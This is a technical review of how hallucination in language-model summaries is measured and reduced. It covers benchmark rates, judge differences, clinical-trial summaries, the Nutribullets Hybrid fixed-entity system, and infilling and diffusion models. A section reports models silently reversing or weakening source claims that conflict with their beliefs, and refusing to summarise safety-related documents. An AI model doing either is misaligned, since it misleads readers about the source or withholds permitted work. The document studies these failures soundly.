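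Hallucination rates rose sharply on Vectara's new leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Vectara attributes the rise to longer and harder articles, and its rates do increase with both length and complexity. However, the company also rewrote the prompt and switched from an open version of HHEM to its commercial one, so the difference between the two leaderboards doesn't measure the effect of the articles alone.

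Several models known for strong reasoning did worse than a small, cheap one. One possible reason is that the reasoning models draw more inferences, which the new prompt forbids. The launch results do not test this explanation.

FaithJudge, which guides a language-model judge with human annotations, gives higher rates. Tamber and colleagues used it to rank 12 models on 511 responses each. Overall rates ranged from 7.6% for an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a later selection of results, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest rate, at 6.3%.

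But these overall rates include question answering and business descriptions written from structured data. Only 222 of the 511 responses are article summaries. On the summaries alone, the 12 models' rates run from 14% to 26%, and Llama 3.1 8B is no longer last. More than half of its hallucinated responses were business descriptions.

The highest rates are from FaithBench, in which Bao and colleagues had people label 750 summaries by ten models from 2024. Annotators found an "unwanted" hallucination, meaning a contradiction or an unsupported and untrue addition, in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries and 73% of Qwen2.5-7B's. The table compares these results.

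| Test | Models | Judge | Summaries with a hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum, 500 articles | Four systems, up to 2020 | Three annotators, unanimous | 73–79% |
| Leaderboard, original articles | Top models of August 2025 | HHEM | 0.6–1.1% |
| Leaderboard, new articles | Models of late 2025 | Commercial HHEM | 3.3% at best, several above 10% |
| FaithJudge, summaries only | 12 models, up to early 2025 | o3-mini with human examples | 14–26% |
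| FaithBench | Ten models of 2024 | Human experts | 40–73% (unwanted only) |

### Why one model gets several rates

The choice of articles has the clearest effect on the measured error rate. FaithJudge flagged 40% of GPT-4o's summaries of FaithBench articles, but only 10% of its summaries of articles from RAGTruth, another human-labelled collection. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 29% and 7%. FaithJudge flagged all 12 models' summaries more often on the FaithBench articles, by factors of about 2.6 to 5.6.

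Bao and colleagues designed FaithBench to be hard. They kept an article only if automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries, and they warn that the rates apply only to such cases. Some passages had also been constructed to confuse a model, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. RAGTruth's 10% isn't a typical rate either, because Tamber and colleagues dropped articles that had no hallucinations in any of the annotated responses.

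The definition of an error matters almost as much. FaithBench uses the label "benign" for additions that the article does not support but readers would accept, such as President Biden's first name, and "questionable" for disputed cases. Counting these two labels as well as unwanted hallucinations raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 48% to 83% and moves it from joint third among the ten models to seventh. GPT-3.5 Turbo moves from second to first.

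Judges also differ in strictness. Tamber and colleagues had three language models apply FaithJudge to the same 511 responses from o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). Gemini also ranked o3-mini ahead of itself, while the other two judges put Gemini first, though the difference was only two responses.

Then there is the unit of measurement. A rate per summary treats one wrong word and ten wrong words alike, and a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. Huang and Lane's word counts show how much the three collections differ:

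| Collection | Average summary length (words) | Hallucinated words per summary | Average share of words hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum summaries from the 2020 study | 20.5 | 9.5 | 46.6% |
| FaithBench | 101.2 | 14.8 | 15.4% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 124.2 | 3.6 | 3.0% |

Nearly half the text of the average summary from 2020 was unsupported. In FaithBench, most summaries contain some kind of hallucination, but about 85% of the words are fine. Some of the difference comes from annotation guidelines, since some datasets mark the shortest faulty phrase and others mark longer passages.

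A low error rate per sentence can also mean a much higher rate per note. *Faithful by Design* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if hallucinations were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one. The clinicians classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment.

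Refusals can also affect a rate. In its new prompt, Vectara tells models to reply with a fixed sentence if they cannot summarise a passage, and it leaves those replies out when it calculates the rate. A model that declined the hardest articles would therefore get a lower rate than if it had answered them. Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model answered, and its top-25 list at launch included only models that answered at least 95%.

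### Which errors occur

When comparing free generation with fixed-entity methods, the kind of error matters more than the overall error rate, but the collections with the most detailed error categories tend to cover the oldest models. FRANK, by Pagnoni and colleagues, dates from 2021. Tamber and colleagues point out that AggreFact, which combines nine summarisation datasets, mostly covers output from fine-tuned models such as BART, T5 and PEGASUS.

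FaithBench covers newer models, but its labels mainly record how serious an error is, so an invented name and a reversed relation can both be labelled "unwanted". SHAM-Bench brings old and new summaries into one format, but reduces the labels to hallucinated or not hallucinated. Neither collection directly shows whether entity errors still make up as large a share of all errors as they did in 2020.

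Indirect evidence suggests that the share has fallen in news summarisation. Akani and colleagues found far more unmatched entities in BART's summaries on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, so the problem depended heavily on the training data. The errors that Ravichander and colleagues traced in CNN/DailyMail summaries by GPT-4-generation models came mostly from mishandling the source. Models that summarise on instruction no longer have to add names and titles as XSum's summaries do.

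Some errors in FaithBench involve only entities that appear in the source. One passage mentions both "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, and *Hourglass*, James Taylor's unrelated fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o's summary puts Disclosure's song on Taylor's album. In a similar example from Bao and colleagues' instructions to annotators, a summary gives koi the weight that the source gives for goldfish. Both are relation errors, which entity precision cannot detect.

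However, models still add information from outside the source. Bao and colleagues expected longer passages to cause more hallucinations, but several models had higher rates on short ones. In a sample of those errors, models had often added information that was missing from the passage and hard to verify elsewhere. Vectara found that longer articles are harder, but the two findings may be compatible because FaithBench has very few passages over 400 words, whereas Vectara's dataset includes articles of tens of thousands of words. Models may add material when they have little to summarise and lose track of the source when they have a lot.

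Huang and Lane provide some more detail, though only for errors that are hard to detect. They asked GPT-5 mini to find the hallucinated passages in SHAM-Bench, which also includes question answering, translation and other tasks. It at least partly located 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 that it had missed:

| Category | Share of missed passages |
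| --- | --- |
| Error in the human label | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

Overgeneralisation was the largest group among the genuine errors, and choosing the entities beforehand would prevent few of these errors. FaithBench's instructions give the example of "Penguins cannot fly" becoming "no birds can fly". But invented names are probably among the easiest errors to detect, so they may be under-represented here. The first row also needs caution, because one OpenAI model was judging the misses of another, and the two may make the same mistakes. If GPT-5.4 was right, about 16% of all the passages that people marked were not hallucinations.

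Entity errors are probably a smaller share of mistakes in news summaries than they were in 2020, but this is an inference from studies that used different error categories. To settle the question, annotators would need to apply one set of categories to old and new models' summaries of the same articles.

### When a model disagrees with the source

Most of these tests use ordinary articles, whose claims a model has little reason to dispute. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested what happens when the source contradicts what a model has learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, that present a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair are the same except for the claim, which the model would be expected to accept in one and reject in the other. Their measure is

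`FaithGap = faithful share when the model agrees − faithful share when it disagrees`

A summary counts as faithful if it reports the source's claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. In an invented example, a source reports that a study linked a vaccine to hair loss. A faithful summary can repeat this and add that other research contradicts it. A summary stating that the study found no link reverses the claim with no sign of the change, even though the study, the vaccine and the condition all come from the source.

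All 22 model versions tested were faithful more often when the source agreed with their beliefs than when it disagreed, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 99% of its summaries faithful when the source agreed and 67% when it disagreed. The gap generally grew with model size within a family, for example from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 for the 70B version. It was close to zero on historical, political and unsettled scientific questions, where models have no firm beliefs.

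The overall gap includes both silently reversed claims and refusals to summarise. On safety-related documents, a 70B version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim 46.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet did so 1.3% of the time and refused to summarise in 46.6% of cases. A refusal is unhelpful but does not mislead the reader about the source, so Claude's large gap is less alarming than it looks.

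Much of the effect appeared during training on human preferences, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one ranked above the other. At that stage, Tulu 3 70B's gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points. Zahraei and colleagues attribute this to preferences that favour harmless answers over faithful ones. When they removed safety data from their own training run, faithfulness on safety-related documents improved by 7.5 points, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety training evidently contributes to the gap but does not explain most of it. Models also replace statements in a source with supposedly correct facts, for example in mathematics.

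Silent reversals became very rare when the researchers switched to real text. Seven models summarised 328 health-misinformation posts under two prompts, and only two of the 4,592 responses reversed a claim. With the direct prompt, 37% to 46% of responses counted as unfaithful, mostly because they weakened the claim. The scoring scheme's examples of weakening include changing "confirmed" to "claims". Many readers would regard that change as ordinary attribution when the post is dubious, so this rate probably overstates the problem.

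Telling a model to stay faithful was an unreliable fix. The median improvement across 15 models was 8.8 points, but five got worse. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a disputed claim accurately and added a disclaimer, which the new instruction forbade. Its faithfulness on one group of safety-related documents then fell by 26.3 points. Asking for near-verbatim extraction of the conclusion produced the smallest gaps for most of the open models, but Claude Sonnet's gap rose to 45.4 points. Retraining on preference pairs rebuilt to rank the faithful summary higher worked better, reducing the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

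### Summaries of clinical trials

Unsupported additions are also prominent in *Faithful by Design*, which studies summaries of clinical trials, where such errors could do real harm. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 completed trials from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, nearly three-quarters of them in oncology. They write separate summaries for healthcare providers, patients and insurers, which gives 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The prompt restricts the models to the trial record and tells them to acknowledge missing data.

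An entailment classifier scored all 1,800 summaries. The average probability that the record entails a sentence was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini. The paper concludes that most sentences have only weak support. However, the classifier compared plain sentences with a whole structured record, which may have lowered the scores of accurate sentences too.

One annotator also scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, where 3 is fully faithful and 1 is a clear violation. Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, at 1.55, followed by the accuracy of numerical results at 2.29, balanced reporting at 2.71 and the handling of statistical claims at 2.73. One annotator and 51 summaries are too few for precise estimates, but avoiding unsupported claims scored so far below the other aspects that it is probably the weakest.

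This is almost the opposite of the pattern in CNN/DailyMail, where stronger models mostly misrepresented what was in the article. The difference may be due to the task, since a fixed-length summary for a patient invites explanation and a registry record contains little. An unsupported claim need not include an invented name or number. The paper's example is a sentence about how a drug works when the record does not contain that information.

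*Faithful by Design* also tests adding published evidence to the prompt as a remedy. The system compares a trial's title and short description with 13,746 abstracts from the medical database PubMed and keeps the 200 most similar. It then uses a knowledge graph of the drugs and diseases each abstract mentions to raise the score of any abstract that shares one with the trial record. The ten highest-scoring abstracts go into the prompt as background, but the model must still take its claims from the trial record.

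Average entailment rose by only 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5 rose by 0.013, or about one sentence in 77. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a change this small is statistically significant. No version used retrieval without the graph, so the graph's own contribution is unknown. The graph can't have helped with every trial, because only 56.8% of the abstracts had any drug or disease links.

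More seriously, the entailment score had essentially no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's ratings of unsupported claims, and nobody rated the new summaries by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the remedy reduced the most common fault. The drugs and diseases only influence which abstracts the model receives, and the model still generates every word of the summary freely.

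## Fixing the entities and generating the text between them

The Nutribullets Hybrid system summarises research on food and health. It first selects the foods, nutrients and medical conditions that a summary will mention, and a language model then writes the text around them. *Nutribullets Hybrid* (Shah, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compares the system with four that generate text freely from the same data, which makes it a fairly direct test of fixing the entities. However, the test is small, and it is old for this field.

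### An ancestor with hand-written wording

The design follows SUMMONS, a summariser of news about terrorism that Radev and McKeown described in *Generating Natural Language Summaries from Multiple On-Line Sources* (1998). Its input is a set of forms rather than articles, with one or more forms per event and 25 fields for facts such as the date, the place, the perpetrator and the number of victims. Information-extraction programs filled in some of the forms, and the researchers filled in others by hand.

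SUMMONS compares the forms and combines them with operators. The contradiction operator, for instance, applies when two forms give the same location but come from different news sources at different times, and at least one other field differs. In one sample output about the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, SUMMONS attributes a count of at least six deaths to Reuters and a count of exactly five to Associated Press.

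A grammar and a lexicon then turn the combined forms into sentences. Radev and McKeown had collected several hundred suitable phrases from news text, so a person had approved the wording of every connection between facts. The system can repeat an error in a form, but it cannot invent a relation for which nobody prepared a phrase.

This control took a lot of manual work. SUMMONS had eight operators and could produce complete sentences for about half of the 200 forms in its test collection. The other forms were incomplete or irrelevant. Radev and McKeown did not evaluate the system beyond that collection, and a new subject would have needed new forms and new extraction rules. Shah and colleagues kept the division of labour but replaced most of the hand-written parts with trained models.

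### Extracting and selecting the facts

Nutribullets Hybrid starts from a few PubMed abstracts about one food. A tagger marks the foods, nutrients and conditions in them. A classifier built on BERT then labels the relation between two entities, which gives a tuple (entity, entity, relation), such as (blueberries, antioxidants, contain) or (tart cherry juice, melatonin levels, increase). For effects on a condition, the possible relations are increase, decrease, satisfy, control and "unclear/insignificant".

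A second model selects the tuples that the summary will use. It picks one tuple at a time until it chooses to stop. At each step, a small neural network f gives a score to every remaining tuple z, based partly on the already selected tuple that most resembles z. The scores become probabilities:

`p(choose z) = exp(f(z)) / sum of exp(f) over all remaining tuples and the option to stop`

Shah and colleagues train this model by reinforcement learning. The model tries a selection, receives a reward, and changes its scores so that selections with high rewards become more likely. The reward for a selection C is

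`R = w_e × R_e + w_d × R_d − r_p × |C|`

R_e measures how similar the selected entities are to those in the human-written summary. R_d is 1 if no two selected tuples are too similar and 0 otherwise. The last term is a small penalty for each tuple. The researchers set the weights w_e, w_d and r_p.

R_e compares entities but not relations. If the human summary is about oats lowering cholesterol, (oats, cholesterol, increase) gets the same reward as (oats, cholesterol, decrease). The selector therefore learns which subjects matter to a reader, but the accuracy of the relation depends on the classifier that supplied it.

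Four fixed rules then determine how far the studies agree:

| Label | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Under-reported | The number of studies is below a threshold |
| Population scoping | The figure for specific populations is below a threshold |
| Contradiction | Two studies give the same pair of entities with different relations |
| Agreement | None of the above |

### Writing around the fixed entities

The last model, called the realiser, receives the selected entities as fixed tokens with blanks around them. Each blank between two entities carries the name of a relation. In the paper's main example, which is about pears, the input looks roughly like this:

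`___ pears (controls) ovarian cancer (decreases) breast cancer ___`

The system puts a prototype, a human-written summary about another food, in front of this line. It picks the prototype at random from training summaries with the same agreement label. The pears case is labelled "contradiction", and its prototype is a summary about kale that ends with a description of the human evidence as mixed. The prototype gives the realiser an example of how people phrase a contradiction, and the fixed entities supply the subject matter.

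The line does not fully specify its meaning. Read literally from left to right, its second half would mean that ovarian cancer decreases breast cancer, so the realiser has to learn that pears are the subject of both relations.

The realiser never receives the abstracts as input. It models P(y | O, C), where y is the summary, O the agreement label and C the selected tuples. If the summary contains a dose, a population or a mechanism that is not in a tuple, that detail must have come from the prototype or from the realiser's training. *Nutri-bullets* (2021), an earlier system by the same four researchers, selects whole spans of text from the abstracts and so gives its writing model more of the original wording.

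### The pears example

Shah and colleagues print excerpts from the four abstracts alongside the tuples from each. The excerpts are about fruit, vegetables and flavonoids (plant compounds that include flavonols, flavones and isoflavones), but none mentions pears.

| Study | Finding in the excerpt | Tuple in the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Results on dietary flavonoids and breast cancer risk are inconsistent | pears, breast cancer, unclear |
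| 2 | Breast cancer is associated with vegetables but not with fruit | fruit, cancers, unclear |
| 2 | Women with a high intake of flavonols and flavones had a lower risk of breast cancer | pears, breast cancer, decreases |
| 3 | Studies of fruit and ovarian cancer conflict | pears, ovarian cancer, unclear |
| 4 | Isoflavones, and perhaps flavonols, may have favourable effects on ovarian cancer risk | pears, ovarian cancer, controls |

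"Pears" probably entered the database because Healthline, the health website that supplied the human summaries, cited these studies in an article on pears. Its writers may have had good reasons for the citations, since pears contain flavonols. But people get isoflavones mainly from soya, so a finding about isoflavones is poor evidence about pears. Unless the rest of these abstracts discusses pears, the fixed entity was already unfaithful to the source before the realiser generated any text.

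The substitution also affects the agreement label. In the excerpts, study 3 and study 4 do not contradict each other, because one is about fruit and the other is about isoflavones. The substitution turns both into findings about pears and ovarian cancer. They then have the same pair of entities with different relations, so the system labels them a contradiction.

According to the finished summary, studies disagree about how pears affect ovarian cancer and "symptoms of breast cancer", and human studies are needed. But the excerpts are about the risk of getting breast cancer, not the symptoms of people who already have it. The call for human studies is also odd, because the excerpts describe epidemiological studies and a comparison of women's diets. Both additions are in the text generated between the entities, so a check for the pairs (pears, ovarian cancer) and (pears, breast cancer) in the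 database would find them and pass the summary.

### Results against free generation

The collection contains 6,640 abstracts, averaging 327 words each. The human summaries average 24.5 words, and each draws on about three abstracts. In the single-issue setting, a summary covers one food and one health issue. This setting has 1,894 examples, with 80% for training and 10%, or about 190, for testing. In the multiple-issues setting, a summary has to cover all of a food's health effects, and there are only 464 examples.

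Two of the baselines, the pointer-generator network and a summariser the paper calls Transformer, take the abstracts as input. Hoang, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) made the Transformer summariser from the language model GPT in *Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Transformers for Abstractive Summarization*. The remaining two baselines, GraphWriter and Entity Data2text, generate text from the database of tuples.

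The main faithfulness measure is the share of entity pairs in the output that also occur in the input abstracts. A second score measures how many of the reference summary's pairs the output contains. The agreement score measures whether the summary's wording fits the agreement label. Three annotators also rated each summary from 1 to 4 for fluency and for relevance (how much information the summary shares with the reference).

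| System | Pairs found in input | Reference pairs covered | Agreement | Relevance | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointer-generator | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| GraphWriter | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 2.76 |
| Entity Data2text | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 2.03 | 3.43 |
| Transformer | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 2.66 | 3.76 |
| Nutribullets Hybrid | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 3.03 | 3.46 |

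With multiple health issues, Nutribullets Hybrid scored 0.90 for pairs found in the input, against 0.73 for the Transformer and 0.69 for the pointer-generator. The comparison favoured the baselines, because they received a correct grouping of the studies by health issue, while Nutribullets Hybrid had to group its own tuples.

The sample outputs fit the scores. The Transformer's output on whole grains includes blueberries as an example, and another sentence describes whole grains as lower in carbohydrates than whole grains. Nutribullets Hybrid produces more varied bullets about weight gain, insulin resistance and diabetes, with small grammatical errors. Shah and colleagues describe their system as "equally fluent", but annotators rated its fluency 3.46, compared with 3.76 for the Transformer.

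GraphWriter has the second-highest share of pairs found in the input but covers almost none of the reference's pairs. A system can evidently do well on the faithfulness measure while writing about things that the human summary left out.

Shah and colleagues also tested updates, in which new studies arrive after someone has written a summary. When the new studies added information, Nutribullets Hybrid covered 0.33 of the reference pairs, and the best baseline covered 0.16. When the researchers artificially introduced conflicting results, Nutribullets Hybrid had an agreement score of 0.76, and no baseline scored above 0.50. There were 103 of these test cases in total.

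### How much of the gain comes from fixing the entities

Nobody rated the summaries for faithfulness by hand. The claim that the system is more faithful therefore depends on the entity-pair score, which, like entity precision, rises when a system repeats what it was given. The score also relies on the same kind of tagger and relation classifier that built the database, so a mistake such as the pears substitution can appear on both sides of the comparison without affecting the result. The matching rule the paper describes compares entities by the similarity of their numerical representations, so a summary with the right pair but the wrong relation could probably still get credit.

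Access to tuples does not explain everything, though, because GraphWriter and Entity Data2text also had the database and scored 0.69 and 0.57. Selecting a few tuples and building the sentence around them seems to have helped too. Human relevance ratings, which do not depend on tuples, also favour Nutribullets Hybrid over every baseline by a clear margin.

The tuples are unreliable. The tagger had an F1 of 0.79 and the relation classifier an accuracy of 0.69, so a realiser that expressed every tuple perfectly would still state many relations wrongly. These errors also create false contradictions. Suppose two studies both find that a food decreases a risk, and the classifier labels each correctly with an independent probability of 0.69. The probability that both labels are right is 0.69², or about 0.48. Even if two wrong labels always matched, the labels would agree in only 57% of cases, and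 the rule would report a contradiction in the other 43%.

A manual check of 179 development examples is consistent with this. Extraction followed by the four rules gave the right agreement label in 78% of the examples, but accuracy was only 56% for contradictions and 52% for population scoping. The population scoping errors arose mostly with review studies that do not mention a population.

The agreement score of 0.89 should be read with particular caution. A program decides what a summary implies by searching for stock phrases. "Conflicting" or "evidence is mixed" counts as a contradiction, "more research is needed" counts as under-reported, and a summary without any such phrase usually counts as agreement. Nutribullets Hybrid receives a prototype containing the appropriate phrase, and the baselines do not. The score therefore mostly shows that the realiser copies the right kind of phrase,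 which is a narrower ability than recognising consensus among studies.

Differences between the underlying models could also account for part of the gain. Hoang and colleagues started from GPT, which was pretrained on a collection of books. For the realiser, Shah and colleagues refer to the default settings of BART, which is pretrained to repair damaged text, a task close to infilling. The paper does not say whether the realiser started from BART's pretrained weights. However, Shah's thesis on the same work, *Contrastive Text Generation* (2021), describes using "large amounts of free data" to train the realiser, so some general pretraining is likely. The pointer-generator network predates this kind of pretraining.

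The Transformer baseline may also have missed part of its input. Shah and colleagues reused code from Hoang and colleagues, who cut every article to 512 tokens. Three abstracts of 327 words come to almost 1,000 words, so if Shah and colleagues kept that limit, the baseline would have read about half of the evidence or less.

The paper does not test BART writing freely from the full abstracts with the same training data, a control that would settle most of this. Even that control would only address the low-data case. With about 1,500 training examples (about 370 for multiple issues), a free generator has little chance to learn the task, and the blueberry sentence looks like the output of a model that has learned Healthline's style without its content. Current language models summarise on instruction without such examples. The experiment is decent evidence that fixing entities helps a small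 model with little data, but weak evidence about larger models or datasets.

### Whether the fixed tokens stay fixed

If every pair in the output came from the database, the pair score should be close to 1, but it was 0.76 on single issues. Tagging errors and entities that the realiser added may explain some of the gap, and the realiser may also have failed to keep its fixed tokens.

Shah and colleagues call the entities "fixed tokens" but describe no mechanism that forces the decoder to reproduce them. Their appendix refers to the BART instructions in the software library fairseq, which include a mask-filling example. The model receives "The cat" and "on the", each followed by a gap, and returns complete sentences such as "The cat was on the ground." It keeps the given words because it has learned to copy them. As far as the paper shows, the realiser works the same way, so the entities in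 its input are likely to appear in the output but not guaranteed to.

*Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (Donahue, Lee and Liang, 2020) identified this weakness and proposed a simple alternative. The model reads the text with its blanks and writes only the missing parts, with a marker after each one. For "She ate ___ for ___", it writes "leftover pasta", a marker, "lunch" and another marker. Ordinary code then inserts these answers into the blanks, so the given words cannot change.

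Infilling reduces quality very little. On short stories, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 15.6, the same as that of a model that rewrites everything. A model that saw only the text before the blank had a perplexity of 18.3. But the infilling model can still write the wrong number of answers, which can leave some blanks empty.

Shen, Quach and colleagues (2020), in *Blank Language Models*, measured how often both kinds of failure occur. They removed 10% to 50% of the words from Yahoo Answers posts and trained sequence-to-sequence models to restore them. The table shows how often the output was invalid, for example because it lacked a given word or still contained a blank.

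| Share of words removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model rewrites the whole text | 15.0% | 22.4% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Model writes only the missing parts | 31.0% | 28.4% | 34.5% | 42.5% | 47.2% |
| Blank language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates do not apply directly to the BART-style realiser, which probably copies better and has only a few entities to preserve. But only five of the 26 words in the pears summary are fixed, so the realiser generates the other 81%, well beyond the range Shen and colleagues tested.

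Their own model avoids the problem by never rewriting a given word. It works on a canvas of words and blanks, and each step has three parts: it picks a blank, picks a word to put there, and decides whether to open new blanks to the left and right of that word. The probability of a step is

`p(blank) × p(word | blank) × p(new blanks | blank, word)`

with every factor also conditioned on the whole canvas. To write "customer service is awesome" from a single blank, the model might place "is" with a blank on each side, then "customer" with a blank to its right, then "awesome" and finally "service". If the canvas begins with "pears" and "ovarian cancer" already on it, they stay there, and each gap can grow to any length. The guarantee did not reduce accuracy, since the model matched or slightly beat the others in reproducing the original posts.

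In one test post, the question is where time goes when it flies, and the answer is that it goes to the centre of the universe to be recycled into new time. Given half of the post's words, the blank language model produced a text about where time came from when it was created. The output keeps all the given words in the same order, including "universe" and "recycled", but the question is now about time's origin instead of its destination.

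An infilling model learns which words plausibly fit between other words. In a story from Donahue and colleagues' tests, Patty is preparing food for friends, and the model fills a gap with a sentence saying that Patty knew they wanted pizza, where the human author had written that the house was spotless. The model's sentence works in a story but would be a hallucination in a summary, so an infilling summariser needs some further connection to its source. In Nutribullets Hybrid, only the relation labels provide this.

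### Diffusion models and text on both sides

Diffusion language models make it easier to hold tokens in place. In training, a program masks a random share t of the tokens in a text and the model predicts the originals. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*, give the loss as

`loss = −average of (1/t) × sum over masked positions i of log p(x_i | partly masked text)`

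To generate text, the model starts from a row of masks. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps some of its predictions and masks the rest again. In Xiong and colleagues' version, a 128-token text generated in eight steps gains 16 tokens per step. A fixed token is never masked, so the model can use it from the first step, whether it comes before or after the gap.

Lee, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling*, overstate the difference when they call this kind of generation "fundamentally unattainable" for models that write from left to right. Donahue and colleagues' left-to-right model also uses the text on both sides of a gap, because the complete template comes before the answers. But it fills earlier gaps before it has access to the content of later ones, while a diffusion model can develop all of them together.

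A different difficulty with diffusion models is that someone has to choose how many masks to put in each gap before the model generates the text there. The 2025 experiments show that this choice affects faithfulness.

### Schema scaffolding

Xiong and colleagues had LLaDA, an open diffusion model, extract seven facts from short biographies, including the person's birthplace, date of death and occupation, and return them as a structured record in JSON. Their method, schema scaffolding, fixes the brackets and field names in advance and leaves masks for the values. Nutribullets Hybrid instead fixes the values and generates the structure around them, but in both methods a model has to fill gaps it did not choose.

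The scaffold almost completely solved the formatting problem. With eight steps, only 35% of the records from an ordinary prompt were valid JSON, compared with nearly all of those from a scaffold. But the rigid version of the scaffold made hallucination more common. The table shows the share of fields containing information that the biography does not support.

| Method | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
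| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 40.4% | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| Prompt with three worked examples | 36.6% | 37.1% | 35.8% |
| Rigid scaffold | 46.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Scaffold that allows "null" | 34.0% | 33.1% | 33.1% |

Xiong and colleagues attribute the increase in hallucination to the rigid scaffold, which reserves space for every value and effectively gives the model no way to leave a slot empty. If a biography gives no date of death, the scaffold still includes masks for one, and the model fills them with something plausible. In the improved version, the prompt tells the model to write "null" for missing information, and the model can also use "null" to fill surplus space. Hallucination then fell below the rate for ordinary prompting.

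The paper also proves that a scaffold reduces the expected error in the masked positions by at least the proportion of the text that it fixes, provided the scaffold matches the correct output. A scaffold with six masks for a nonexistent date does not meet this condition, which may be why the rigid version did worse in practice than would be expected from the theorem.

Even the best version is a poor extractor. A third of its fields contained unsupported information, and its F1 for the values was 0.13, up from 0.07 with the ordinary prompt. Three worked examples in the prompt achieved much of the same reduction in hallucination without a scaffold. Still, the hallucination rate was about 13 points lower with the scaffold that gave the model an acceptable way to leave a slot empty than with the other scaffold.

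For summaries with fixed entities, the equivalent risk is that the selector puts two entities side by side when the source does not connect them, and the infilling model then has to write something between them. The "unclear/insignificant" relation in Nutribullets Hybrid is a partial safeguard, because it lets the realiser mention a food and a condition without asserting an effect.

### Template infilling

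Lee and colleagues place fixed phrases, which they call anchors, throughout the answer. With a question c, anchors A_1 to A_n and masked spans M_1 to M_n, the sequence is

`c, A_1, M_1, A_2, M_2, ..., A_n, M_n`

and the model fills each span according to p(M_i | c, A_1, ..., A_n), so even the first span depends on the last anchor. The anchors are general phrases that divide an answer into stages, such as a heading for the given information and another for the result. The same set serves for every problem of a given type.

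They address the length problem by letting spans grow. If the model's confidence in any token of a span falls below a threshold, the program inserts more masks there, up to eight per step and at most ten times. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the diffusion model Dream solved 8.9% without a template. Minimal anchors raised this to 24.9%, more detailed anchors to 36.0%, and growing spans to 44.6%.

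The template raised scores by an average of 9.4 percentage points across four models and four tasks in mathematics, programming and trip planning. Lee and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but the base version of LLaDA did slightly worse on average with the template, and its programming score dropped from 35.4% to 28.1%. The baselines were also at an unusual disadvantage, because the models had to produce all 128 tokens in parallel, and untemplated output often collapsed into repetition under that condition.

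The study shows that a diffusion model can use fixed text that comes after the gap it is filling, and that infilling works better when the gap's length is flexible. However, solving a mathematics problem is a different task from staying within a source, the study's anchors contain no facts, and it reports no hallucination rate.

Diffusion models may not be the best choice for the connecting text. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared them with left-to-right models of matching architecture, size and pretrained weights, and found that the diffusion models hallucinated more. Some of the failures were specific to diffusion, such as stopping too early or leaving the denoising incomplete. A summariser built on such a model would be certain to keep its entities but might state more falsehoods about them. The nearest research is *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language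 Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), which examines whether these models are faithful to structured input. That task is much like the realiser's, which is to turn tuples into sentences. In October 2026, the paper still described the question as unexplored.

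## The argument that fixed entities constrain the facts

The case for systems like Nutribullets Hybrid starts from an assumption about what language models do badly. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition*, divide a summary into facts, which models tend to invent, and a template of generic wording, which models write well. If another program supplies the facts, the model only has to do the part it is good at. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

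1. Many of the factual errors in freely generated summaries lie in the entities.
2. The generator cannot change a fixed entity.
3. The fixed entities are correct and well chosen.
4. The connecting text adds nothing false.

The conclusion is that fixing the entities removes many of the errors of free generation and leaves a faithful summary. The argument fails if any premise is false.

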